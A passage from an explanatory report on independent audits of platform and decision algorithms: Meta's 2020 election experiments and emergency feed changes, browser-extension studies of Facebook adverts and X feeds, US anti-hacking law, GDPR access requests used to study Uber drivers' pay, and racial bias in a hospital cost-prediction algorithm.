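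*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that people who deactivated Facebook in the experiment scored 0.060 of a standard deviation better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Those who deactivated Instagram scored 0.041 of a standard deviation better, but this gain was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes.

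### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

While the experiments ran, Meta also changed the ranking system for other users. It made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, many of them meant to slow false claims of election fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes undermined the comparison between the ranked and chronological feeds.

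The original paper, by Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues, reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. For part of the experiment, however, Meta had altered the ranked feed to show less of that content. The paper did not report the changes, so readers could easily take the result as a finding about Facebook's normal ranking system.

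Bagchi and colleagues estimated the size of the problem using the dataset of web links that Facebook had released through Social Science One. They classed news sites as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The untrustworthy sites' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the 40.9%.

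A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency changes, the ranked feed would have contained 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. If the amount in the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's figure is 59.1. If the emergency changes lowered that figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal system would have produced 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78. If they had the same effect but applied only from 3 November, they covered 51 of the 91 days, and the normal figure would be about 68.

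On these assumptions, the ranked feed still does better, but by a smaller margin. The assumptions are shaky because Bagchi and colleagues measured links to news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated violations. The drop in views may also have had other causes, because the amount of election misinformation was changing.

Evidence from a December 2024 project paper, *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, supports the view that Meta's emergency measures had a large effect. The paper followed chains of reshared posts. According to Iyer, views of large chains of misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, around the time Meta introduced them. If so, some of the changes began before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. The paper also found that misinformation travelled through longer chains than other content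 but spread more slowly, and that older users produced the larger chains.

Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues replied that this caveat did not tell readers the system had changed during the experiment. *Science* published their letter in September 2024 with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors accepted that Meta's measures might have affected the paper's conclusions and wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter would provide. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of the project's academics, complained that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

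The criticism applies most strongly to the finding about untrustworthy content. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but one group had a chronological feed and the other had a feed altered by emergency measures. The null result for attitudes has the same limit, since a normal feed might have polarised people more. In the later experiment, cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes, so a 24% change in that exposure probably had little effect on them either. But both groups in that experiment also used Facebook during the emergency, and the measures may have altered more than misinformation.

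The objection applies less to the other experiments. People whose feeds lost reshares or like-minded posts still had ranked feeds, so the emergency changes presumably affected both them and the control group. The deactivation experiment ended on election day, before the measures that followed the vote.

### Independence by permission

Wagner published his assessment, "Independence by Permission", in *Science* in 2023. He called the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think it should be a model for later collaborations, because the academics were independent only to the extent that Meta allowed.

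The outside researchers had a great deal of freedom in choosing which outcomes to study. They chose polarisation, participation, knowledge and trust in democratic institutions, and wrote down what they expected to find. Meta did not stop them from publishing findings that misinformation sources had overwhelmingly conservative audiences, or that using Facebook might increase belief in false claims. Columbia Journalism Review reported that, according to Wagner and several of the researchers, Meta supplied virtually all the data the researchers requested.

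The academics had less freedom over what to test. Some wanted to design new versions of the feed that might reduce polarisation or help people recognise true information. Meta refused, so the experiments removed or weakened existing features of Facebook. They could show that a chronological feed didn't solve these problems, but not whether a better ranking system would have. Wagner also found that Meta was more reluctant to let researchers closely read what people had written than to provide totals of likes and shares.

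Asking some questions required knowledge that only Meta had. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, and that another group on the project was working with a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. In either case, the academics could not ask for a dataset they did not know existed. Outsiders have the same problem with the emergency changes, and still do not know when most of them took effect.

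Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the feed, which they told Wagner were probably the least likely to show large effects. This order made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse. But as a result, the first headlines were mostly about Facebook's lack of influence, while the study of how misinformation spread appeared 17 months later.

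The University of Michigan archives data from the project, and other researchers can apply for approval to analyse them in a secure environment, according to Princeton University. Those approved can rerun the published analyses, but they cannot check the original logs for what Meta's processing left out.

Repeating the feed experiments would require Meta's cooperation. The company placed the invitations in people's feeds, estimated their political leanings, changed the ranking on its own servers and linked survey answers to records of what each person had seen. Outsiders can repeat the deactivation experiment more easily, because they can pay people to log off without the company's help. The 2018 study did this with 2,897 participants recruited through adverts.

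## Studies run without the company's permission: Facebook adverts and X's feed

Researchers can study what a platform shows people without the company's consent by asking volunteers to install a *browser extension*, a small program that runs in their web browser. The extension can copy the adverts and posts that reach the browser, or rearrange them before they appear on the screen. With enough volunteers, researchers can collect data on what people were shown and even run randomised experiments on a feed.

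### Political adverts on Facebook

Facebook has a public archive of political adverts, the Ad Library. Users could also open a short explanation of why they were seeing an advert, but Facebook did not publish these explanations. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student at New York University (NYU), and Damon McCoy, an associate professor there, built an extension called Ad Observer to collect them. It copied the adverts that volunteers saw, and their explanations, into a public database (Common Dreams, 2021). The team combined these records with Facebook's own data, according to The Markup. It published the results on a website, the Ad Observatory, which had been running since 15 September 2020, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Facebook Disables Ad Observatory; Academicians and Journalists Fire Back*. Journalists could look up who had paid for an advert, how much they had spent and whom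 they had targeted.

The volunteers' records also exposed gaps in the archive. The Verge's *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (2021) reports that the researchers showed Facebook sometimes failed to label political adverts as political. A search of adverts labelled as political would miss these, but the extension could record them if a volunteer saw them. It could not record adverts that no volunteer saw, so the researchers could not use the records to work out how large the gaps were.

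Shortly before the November 2020 election, Facebook sent Edelson and McCoy a letter demanding that they stop using the extension and take down their results, according to Flux (2021). They carried on. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its APIs, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). Edelson said this happened hours after the team told Facebook it was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suggestive, though the dispute was already almost a year old. Carroll (2021), in *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*, quotes Facebook's reply that it had tried for months to give three of the researchers the access they wanted in a way that protected privacy.

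Facebook took no action against the extension, according to The Markup. But the researchers needed personal accounts to use Facebook's public research tools, so they lost the official data they had been combining with the volunteers' records. In *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next*, Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote that they had to suspend their work on vaccine misinformation, distrust in elections and the Capitol riot. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who had relied on the project for data also lost it, Edelson said in The Independent's *Facebook shuts down accounts of researchers studying political ads on platform*.

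### Facebook's privacy argument

Facebook gave privacy as its reason. It objected that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to user profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. This is a serious concern in principle. A volunteer can agree to share her own records but can't consent for other people whose names appear on her screen, and Cambridge Analytica had obtained most of its data through users' friends. But the evidence of harm in this case was weak. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's handling of privacy, and its chief security officer wrote that Facebook's claims "simply do not hold water", as The Verge reported.

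Facebook also said it had acted "in line with our privacy program" (Washington Square News, *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers*, 2021). Many people took this to mean that its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had required it to act. Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate, as Facebook had by then acknowledged. The settlement allowed exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". Levine complained that Facebook had not warned the FTC before invoking the settlement, and said he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext.

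The letter refuted Facebook's legal excuse but did not reopen the accounts. Levine noted that the FTC does not settle individual disputes between Facebook and others. Facebook could choose whether to make an exception for the researchers.

### Reordering X's feed

Some of the academics in Meta's 2020 election study had wanted to test new designs for the feed, and Meta refused. An extension offers a way round such a refusal. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used one to test whether hostile political posts on X make people colder towards the other party. An earlier version of the paper, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, explains the procedure:

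1. A participant opens X's ranked feed, "For You", on a computer. X sends a batch of about 35 posts, and the extension forwards it to the researchers' server before anything appears on the screen.
2. A small language model picks out the political posts.
3. GPT-3.5, a larger language model from OpenAI, checks each political post for eight attitudes. They include dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expresses at least four of the eight counts as hostile.
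4. The server reorders the batch and sends it back to the browser.

This added about three seconds when the feed first opened, for the control groups as well.

The team ran two experiments side by side. In one, hostile posts moved down the feed by

position × number of attitudes × 10

places. A post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes would therefore drop 150 places, where only a determined scroller would find it. In the other experiment, the server added hostile posts near the top of the feed. The researchers could not search X's full stock of posts, so they borrowed posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics in the previous 24 hours.

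Participants came from two survey companies in July and August 2024. All were Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were political. Of the 5,626 people who started the screening, only 1,256 finished the study, partly because many had tried to join from a phone or an unsupported browser. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven. The next day, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. They had also answered occasional questions inside the feed.

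| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study (95% range) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, inside the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, inside the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

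Piccardi and colleagues compare a change of 2 points to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. The true size of the effect is uncertain. Based on a pilot with 70 people, the team had planned for a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 points, but the width of the uncertainty ranges in the results implies that the real chance was only slightly above 50%. Experiments with so little statistical power tend to overestimate the effects they detect.

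It is much harder to doubt that there was some effect. If hostile posts made no difference, two results this large, each in the predicted direction, would occur by chance about once in 3,000 attempts. Participants were also unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% had noticed no change to their experience of X.

A 23% increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91% cut, which is odd. The added posts came from the 100 with the highest scores, so they may have been unusually nasty, or the similarity may be a coincidence. Nobody knows how long the effects last, but the differences in anger had disappeared by the final survey.

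### A larger and longer experiment

Extensions can support larger studies than the ten-day one with 1,256 people, which was small by Meta's standards. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 election. The team held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of its own. One method raised posts that showed compassion or reasoning and lowered insults and outrage. Another filled up to 15% of the feed with articles from 95 credible, politically varied news sources.

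Together, the five methods reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 of a standard deviation. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers detected no effect on news knowledge, well-being or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook but 0.32 minutes more on X, so making a feed less divisive does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

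The polarisation result passed the usual 5% threshold, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. It would be more convincing if it were replicated. It is also more consistent with the null results from Meta's study than the headlines suggest. When Meta showed people fewer like-minded posts, the academics could rule out effects of 0.12 of a standard deviation or more, but they could not rule out one of 0.027. Andrew Guess and Joshua Tucker worked on both studies.

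### Switching X's ranking on and off

Researchers could test X's own ranking without a browser extension because in 2023 users could choose between the ranked feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 76% had previously used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

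Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, the researchers could therefore compare those who switched the ranking on with those who left it off. Among the other 3,759, they compared those who switched it off with those who left it on. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching the ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
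| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 of a standard deviation in a conservative direction, with a 95% range from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved them by 0.017, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation.

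Gauthier and colleagues think X's ranked feed has a lasting effect on whom people follow. To see what the ranking promoted, they asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and 784 did so at the start. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see posts from the accounts they started following while the ranking was on.

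This could be why Meta's switch to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes. But X in 2023 had different content and a different owner from Facebook in 2020, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

The X study also has a weakness. Users were chosen at random to switch feeds, but the two columns of the table describe different kinds of people. Those who had originally chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as having a stronger wish to control what they see. Compliance was less of a problem, as about 85% of users said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension found that 89% of those who ran it were on the right setting.

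### What outsiders gain and lose

In the *Science* paper, Piccardi and colleagues complain that earlier research could only cover changes "that the platforms themselves are willing to test and publish". With an extension, the researcher chooses the hypothesis, and nobody at the company can veto it or decide which result comes out first. Extensions also record what participants see, and Stray and colleagues collected 196 million posts and comments this way. The data and code for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* are public, so other researchers can check its analysis more easily than that of Meta's study, where they must apply to use the data.

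Size is the most obvious cost.

| Experiment | People analysed | Length of the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test of like-minded sources | 23,377 | About three months | Posts from like-minded sources moved down |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256, in two experiments | Seven days | Hostile posts moved down, or added |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, in six groups | Up to six months | Five new ranking methods |
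| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | About seven weeks | Ranked feed or chronological feed |

Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of participants. The test of fewer hostile posts had 727 participants. Meta's experiment had 32 times as many, so its margins would be five to six times narrower, all else being equal. Smaller samples also make it hard to compare subgroups. In the study of X's two feeds, Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the effect, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that they had too few participants to test this reliably.

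Outsiders also have to find people who will install software that reads their feed, or change a setting for money. Such people may be unusual, though Meta's participants were also volunteers. The browser extensions in these experiments work only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues could not alter what their participants saw in mobile apps, which probably made the measured effects smaller.

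An extension cannot change the ranking system itself. It works on the few dozen posts the company has already selected, and can add others only if the researchers supply them. A company could change which posts the system considers. It could also give new users a different feed from their first day, which would be the cleanest test of whether the ranked feed has lasting effects.

Like Meta's experiments, these studies cannot detect effects on society as a whole. Stray and colleagues expect that effects would grow if a platform adopted their methods for all users, which is plausible but untested.

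Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the company can also change its system during a study without telling anyone. Meta's emergency measures in 2020 show that partnering with the company doesn't guarantee protection against this. An independent team that keeps a browser extension running throughout the study at least has its own record of what participants saw.

### Legal risk in the United States

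A company's terms of service are a contract with its users, and they commonly ban fake accounts and automated data collection. Researchers who break them may lose their accounts, as Edelson and McCoy did, or be sued. For years researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed "authorized access", and obtain information by doing so. If the terms of service set the limits of authorised access, breaking them could be a federal crime.

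In 2016 Christian Sandvig, who had published his classification of audits two years earlier, challenged the law in court with three other academics and a journalism organisation. By the final ruling, only the claim of computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove remained. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on hiring websites to check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They would label the profiles and vacancies as fake to avoid misleading real people, but the sites' terms still banned false information.

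In March 2020 Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided the case, listed as *Sandvig v. Sessions* but better known as *Sandvig v. Barr*, after a later attorney general. He held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. MLex's *Violating website terms of service isn't a crime, federal judge rules* (2020) quotes his reasoning that such terms do not give people adequate notice of what could send them to prison, and that treating them as criminal law would in effect let private companies write that law.

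Bates found that the researchers' plans were legal and therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the constitution's guarantee of free speech protects such research. The ruling does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, according to ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020). Companies could also still sue over breaches of their terms of service, as Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020) noted.

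In June 2021, two months before Facebook closed the NYU accounts, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in a six-to-three decision. As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, someone who may obtain information for certain purposes does not break the CFAA by obtaining it for another purpose. They break it only if they enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", according to SCOTUSblog.

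The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had brought the Sandvig case, took the Supreme Court's ruling to settle the matter. Its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* says that breaking terms of service is not enough on its own for liability under the CFAA. But the court left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies can too. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found the footnote confusing because he thought the ruling had answered that question. JD Supra expected that later courts would have to decide it.

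Whether the law counts only technical barriers or also contracts matters for audits like Wilson and Mislove's. Suppose a hiring website bans fake profiles in its terms, but its software lets anybody sign up. A researcher who creates a fake profile there has bypassed no technical barrier, but she may have broken the law if contracts count. Volunteers with an extension face less legal risk, since they open their own feeds from their own accounts. A researcher who opens a new account after the company has closed her old one is in a weaker position, because the company can argue that it had already withdrawn her access.

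None of this would have helped the NYU team, because Facebook did not need the CFAA to close their accounts. After Levine's letter, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University called on Facebook to add an exception to its terms for research that protects privacy and serves the public interest. The legal safe harbour that King and Persily had asked for after their dispute with Facebook would be more secure than such an exception, which the company could withdraw.

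## Records held by drivers and hospitals: Uber's pay and a health-care algorithm

Researchers have used records from drivers and hospitals to study algorithms without their makers' consent. Uber's app doesn't show drivers what their passengers paid, so a browser extension on a driver's device, which can copy only what reaches the screen, can't reveal how much of each fare the company keeps. But Uber stores the figure, and people in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. A hospital that buys a program to choose patients for extra care has both the program's scores and the patients' medical records.

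### Access requests as a research method

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and the UK kept this right after leaving the EU. Anyone can use it by sending the company a *data subject access request*. The company must comply unless the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive".

One driver's records reveal little about a pricing system, because a month of low pay may be due to chance. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) pooled the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Drivers signed a document allowing the non-profit to request their data on their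 behalf.

Getting a response from platforms often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, according to Binns and colleagues. In a separate dispute, six Uber drivers went to court to get their data and an explanation of how Uber's systems affected their work. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, in 2023. The court ordered them to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

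A typical response from Uber contained 40 to 45 disorganised files. The researchers worked out what the fields meant from Uber's guide, drivers' weekly earnings reports and conversations with drivers. They wrote a program to clean and join the files, and ran it on a laptop that stayed in Worker Info Exchange's office. Before taking data away for analysis, they removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code.

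Uber had removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports when it changed its pricing, and it bans drivers from asking passengers what they paid. The files included the fares but had no trip number linking each fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched the two by time.

### Pay before and after dynamic pricing

Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced *dynamic pricing* in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the rest of the UK. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

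Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time a driver spends on a trip or on the way to pick up a passenger. A UK employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in to the app waiting for a job, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2021.

| Average pay per hour, in real terms | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
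| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These figures do not subtract fuel, insurance and other costs. Dividing the first row by the second suggests drivers had a job for roughly 60% of their working time before the change and 53% after it. Longer waits therefore account for most of the fall in pay. Drivers blamed a recruitment drive, which could have lengthened the waits even under the old prices.

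Average pay can also change because different people are driving. For 114 drivers with records throughout the two years, average pay per hour fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if they adjusted the figures in the table for inflation but not these. Of the 114, 93 earned less per hour than before and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues also plot the two groups separately and find that their pay diverged after the change. This is weak evidence of growing inequality, because sorting drivers by whether their pay rose or fell guarantees that the groups will diverge.

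### Uber's share of the fare

After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its average share of the fare per trip stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Only 46% of drivers kept an average of at least 75% of the fare.

Uber can earn more even though its average share per trip has not changed, because it takes a larger share of expensive trips. For example, if Uber took a fixed 25% of two hypothetical fares, £10 and £40, it would keep £12.50. If it instead took 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £40 fare, its average share per trip would still be 25%, but it would keep £1 and £16, a total of £17, or 34% of what the passengers paid.

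Binns and colleagues calculated that Uber kept £8.47, before its other costs, for each hour a driver spent on a trip between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, a rise of 38%. The real increase may be smaller, because UK prices rose sharply between those periods and Binns and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted for this.

An Uber spokesman had already responded to media reports that the company's cut could reach 47%. He said such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The study supports him on the average per trip. Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip. Unlike the researchers, Uber subtracts passengers' discounts and third-party fees from its share when calculating this average.

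American researchers have tried a similar approach without a nationwide right of access like the GDPR's. *FairFare* (2025) gathered data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found that Uber's fees averaged $7.44 on a customer charge of $24.71, or 30%. Binns and colleagues note that these projects depend on outside data services such as Argyle, while an access request gets data directly from the company.

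### Whether pay became harder to predict

Drivers complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained regression models on one year's trips and used them to predict drivers' pay in another year. The models used more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day. The measure of success was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from average pay)

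A perfect model scores 1. A model that guesses the average for every trip scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

| Year of the trips | Model trained on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2021 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 2022 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2017 | 0.79 |
| 2024 | 2022 | −0.22 |
| 2024 | 2019 | 0.83 |
| 2024 | 2023 | 0.89 |

Binns and colleagues conclude that experience from before dynamic pricing no longer helped to predict pay. The drop from 0.84 to −54.02 seems to support this conclusion, but other results in the same table do not. A model trained on trips from 2019 predicted pay in 2024 almost as well as one trained on trips from 2023. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, the 2019 model should have failed too.

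A score as low as −54 may instead result from a problem with the 2022 data. Uber changed the meaning of at least one field in February 2022, and a model that relied on such a field could make enormous errors a year later. This explanation is a guess, but the possibility makes the predictability result the least secure in the study. The evidence that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip is much stronger, because it comes directly from fares and payments.

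### Who took part and what the records leave out

The 258 volunteers are about one in 400 of Uber's UK drivers. They had signed up with a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers. They were also somewhat younger, with 58% under 40, compared with 52% in a 2019 study that used a random sample of Uber's own records. Drivers who quit soon after the new pricing arrived were probably less likely to take part, because the study used only responses received from October 2023.

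The selection problem may also affect the result on how Uber splits fares. A driver's grievances can't change the split, but Uber's chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the company was working on "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". If prices depend on the driver, an unusual group of drivers may get an unusual split.

In the records, the fare field stopped showing what passengers had paid in February 2022, around the time Uber changed its payment terms in response to the Supreme Court ruling, and showed it again only when dynamic pricing began. Uber's share is therefore unknown for the year just before dynamic pricing. The files also do not show how the algorithm set a price or why it offered a job to one driver and not another. If drivers had a rival app open while they waited, some of their unpaid time on Uber may have been paid work elsewhere.

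Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing too. Uber could measure that effect by randomly assigning drivers to the old and new systems. Researchers can use an access request to get the results of Uber's decisions about a driver, but not to make the company run an experiment.

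### The proposal to narrow the right

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The changes would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if someone abused their GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted by Mondaq. Worker Info Exchange's drivers authorise requests for advocacy and research, so a company could argue that their purpose was not data protection. Mondaq calls the practical effect speculative because companies could still refuse only requests that were manifestly unfounded or excessive.

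Two researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. According to Turki, they concluded that workers would find it harder to get similar results. An employer could object, for example, that a worker was gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The institute has an obvious interest in the matter, but the Commission's wording does make that objection easier to raise.

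According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities wanted refusals to depend on whether the person had an abusive intention, not on whether the request had another purpose. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, took that approach in a June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The draft required the company to demonstrate the intention. It also gave an example of abuse that might still cause problems for drivers in a legal dispute: a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure".

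The Council did not adopt that draft in June. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to the industry association AAVIT. The governments agreed on a position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Negotiations on the final text can then begin. In June, two of the Parliament's committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps the safeguards for people's data rights proposed in an earlier text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

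The current right of access therefore still applies. Any change to it would affect similar studies in the EU, but would not directly affect those in the UK, which now has its own data protection law.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Access requests suit systems that affect people who can organise and ask for their data, but patients may not know that an algorithm has scored them. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) instead got their evidence from a customer, a large American teaching hospital that used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care.

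The extra care included dedicated nurses and more appointments for people with complex health needs. Each year the algorithm gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in roughly the top 45%. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next. Predicting cost was reasonable, because sick people usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons include poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and doctors' bias.

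Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists regularly and the other struggles to get appointments. The first patient's care will probably cost more next year. An algorithm that correctly predicts costs will give that patient a higher score, although both need the same help.

At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

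No real algorithm could be expected to achieve that second figure, because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year the score was meant to predict. The researchers also trained three algorithms on the same kind of data, each with a different target. These give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses found in the top 3% |
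|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to illness almost doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose people at random from those with similar scores.

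### Why the scores were not enough

With black-box access, outsiders could have submitted pairs of invented patients who differed only in race. The two scores in each pair would have been identical, because race was not an input. Comparing average scores would have been misleading too, since Black patients scored slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th for white patients.

Researchers therefore need to know what happened to patients afterwards, and they need to choose the right outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues treated the algorithm as unbiased for an outcome Y if, at every score R,

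average Y for Black patients with score R = average Y for white patients with score R

The algorithm roughly passes when the outcome is cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care for Black patients cost $35,541 and care for white patients cost $34,059. But it fails when the outcome is health, because the hospital's diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings all showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

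The researchers could have found the gap with only the scores and health outcomes, but to explain it they also needed the inputs and the algorithm's target. These let them trace the bias to the use of cost as a stand-in for illness and test other targets. An expert with only the algorithm's code might have suspected the problem but could not have measured it.

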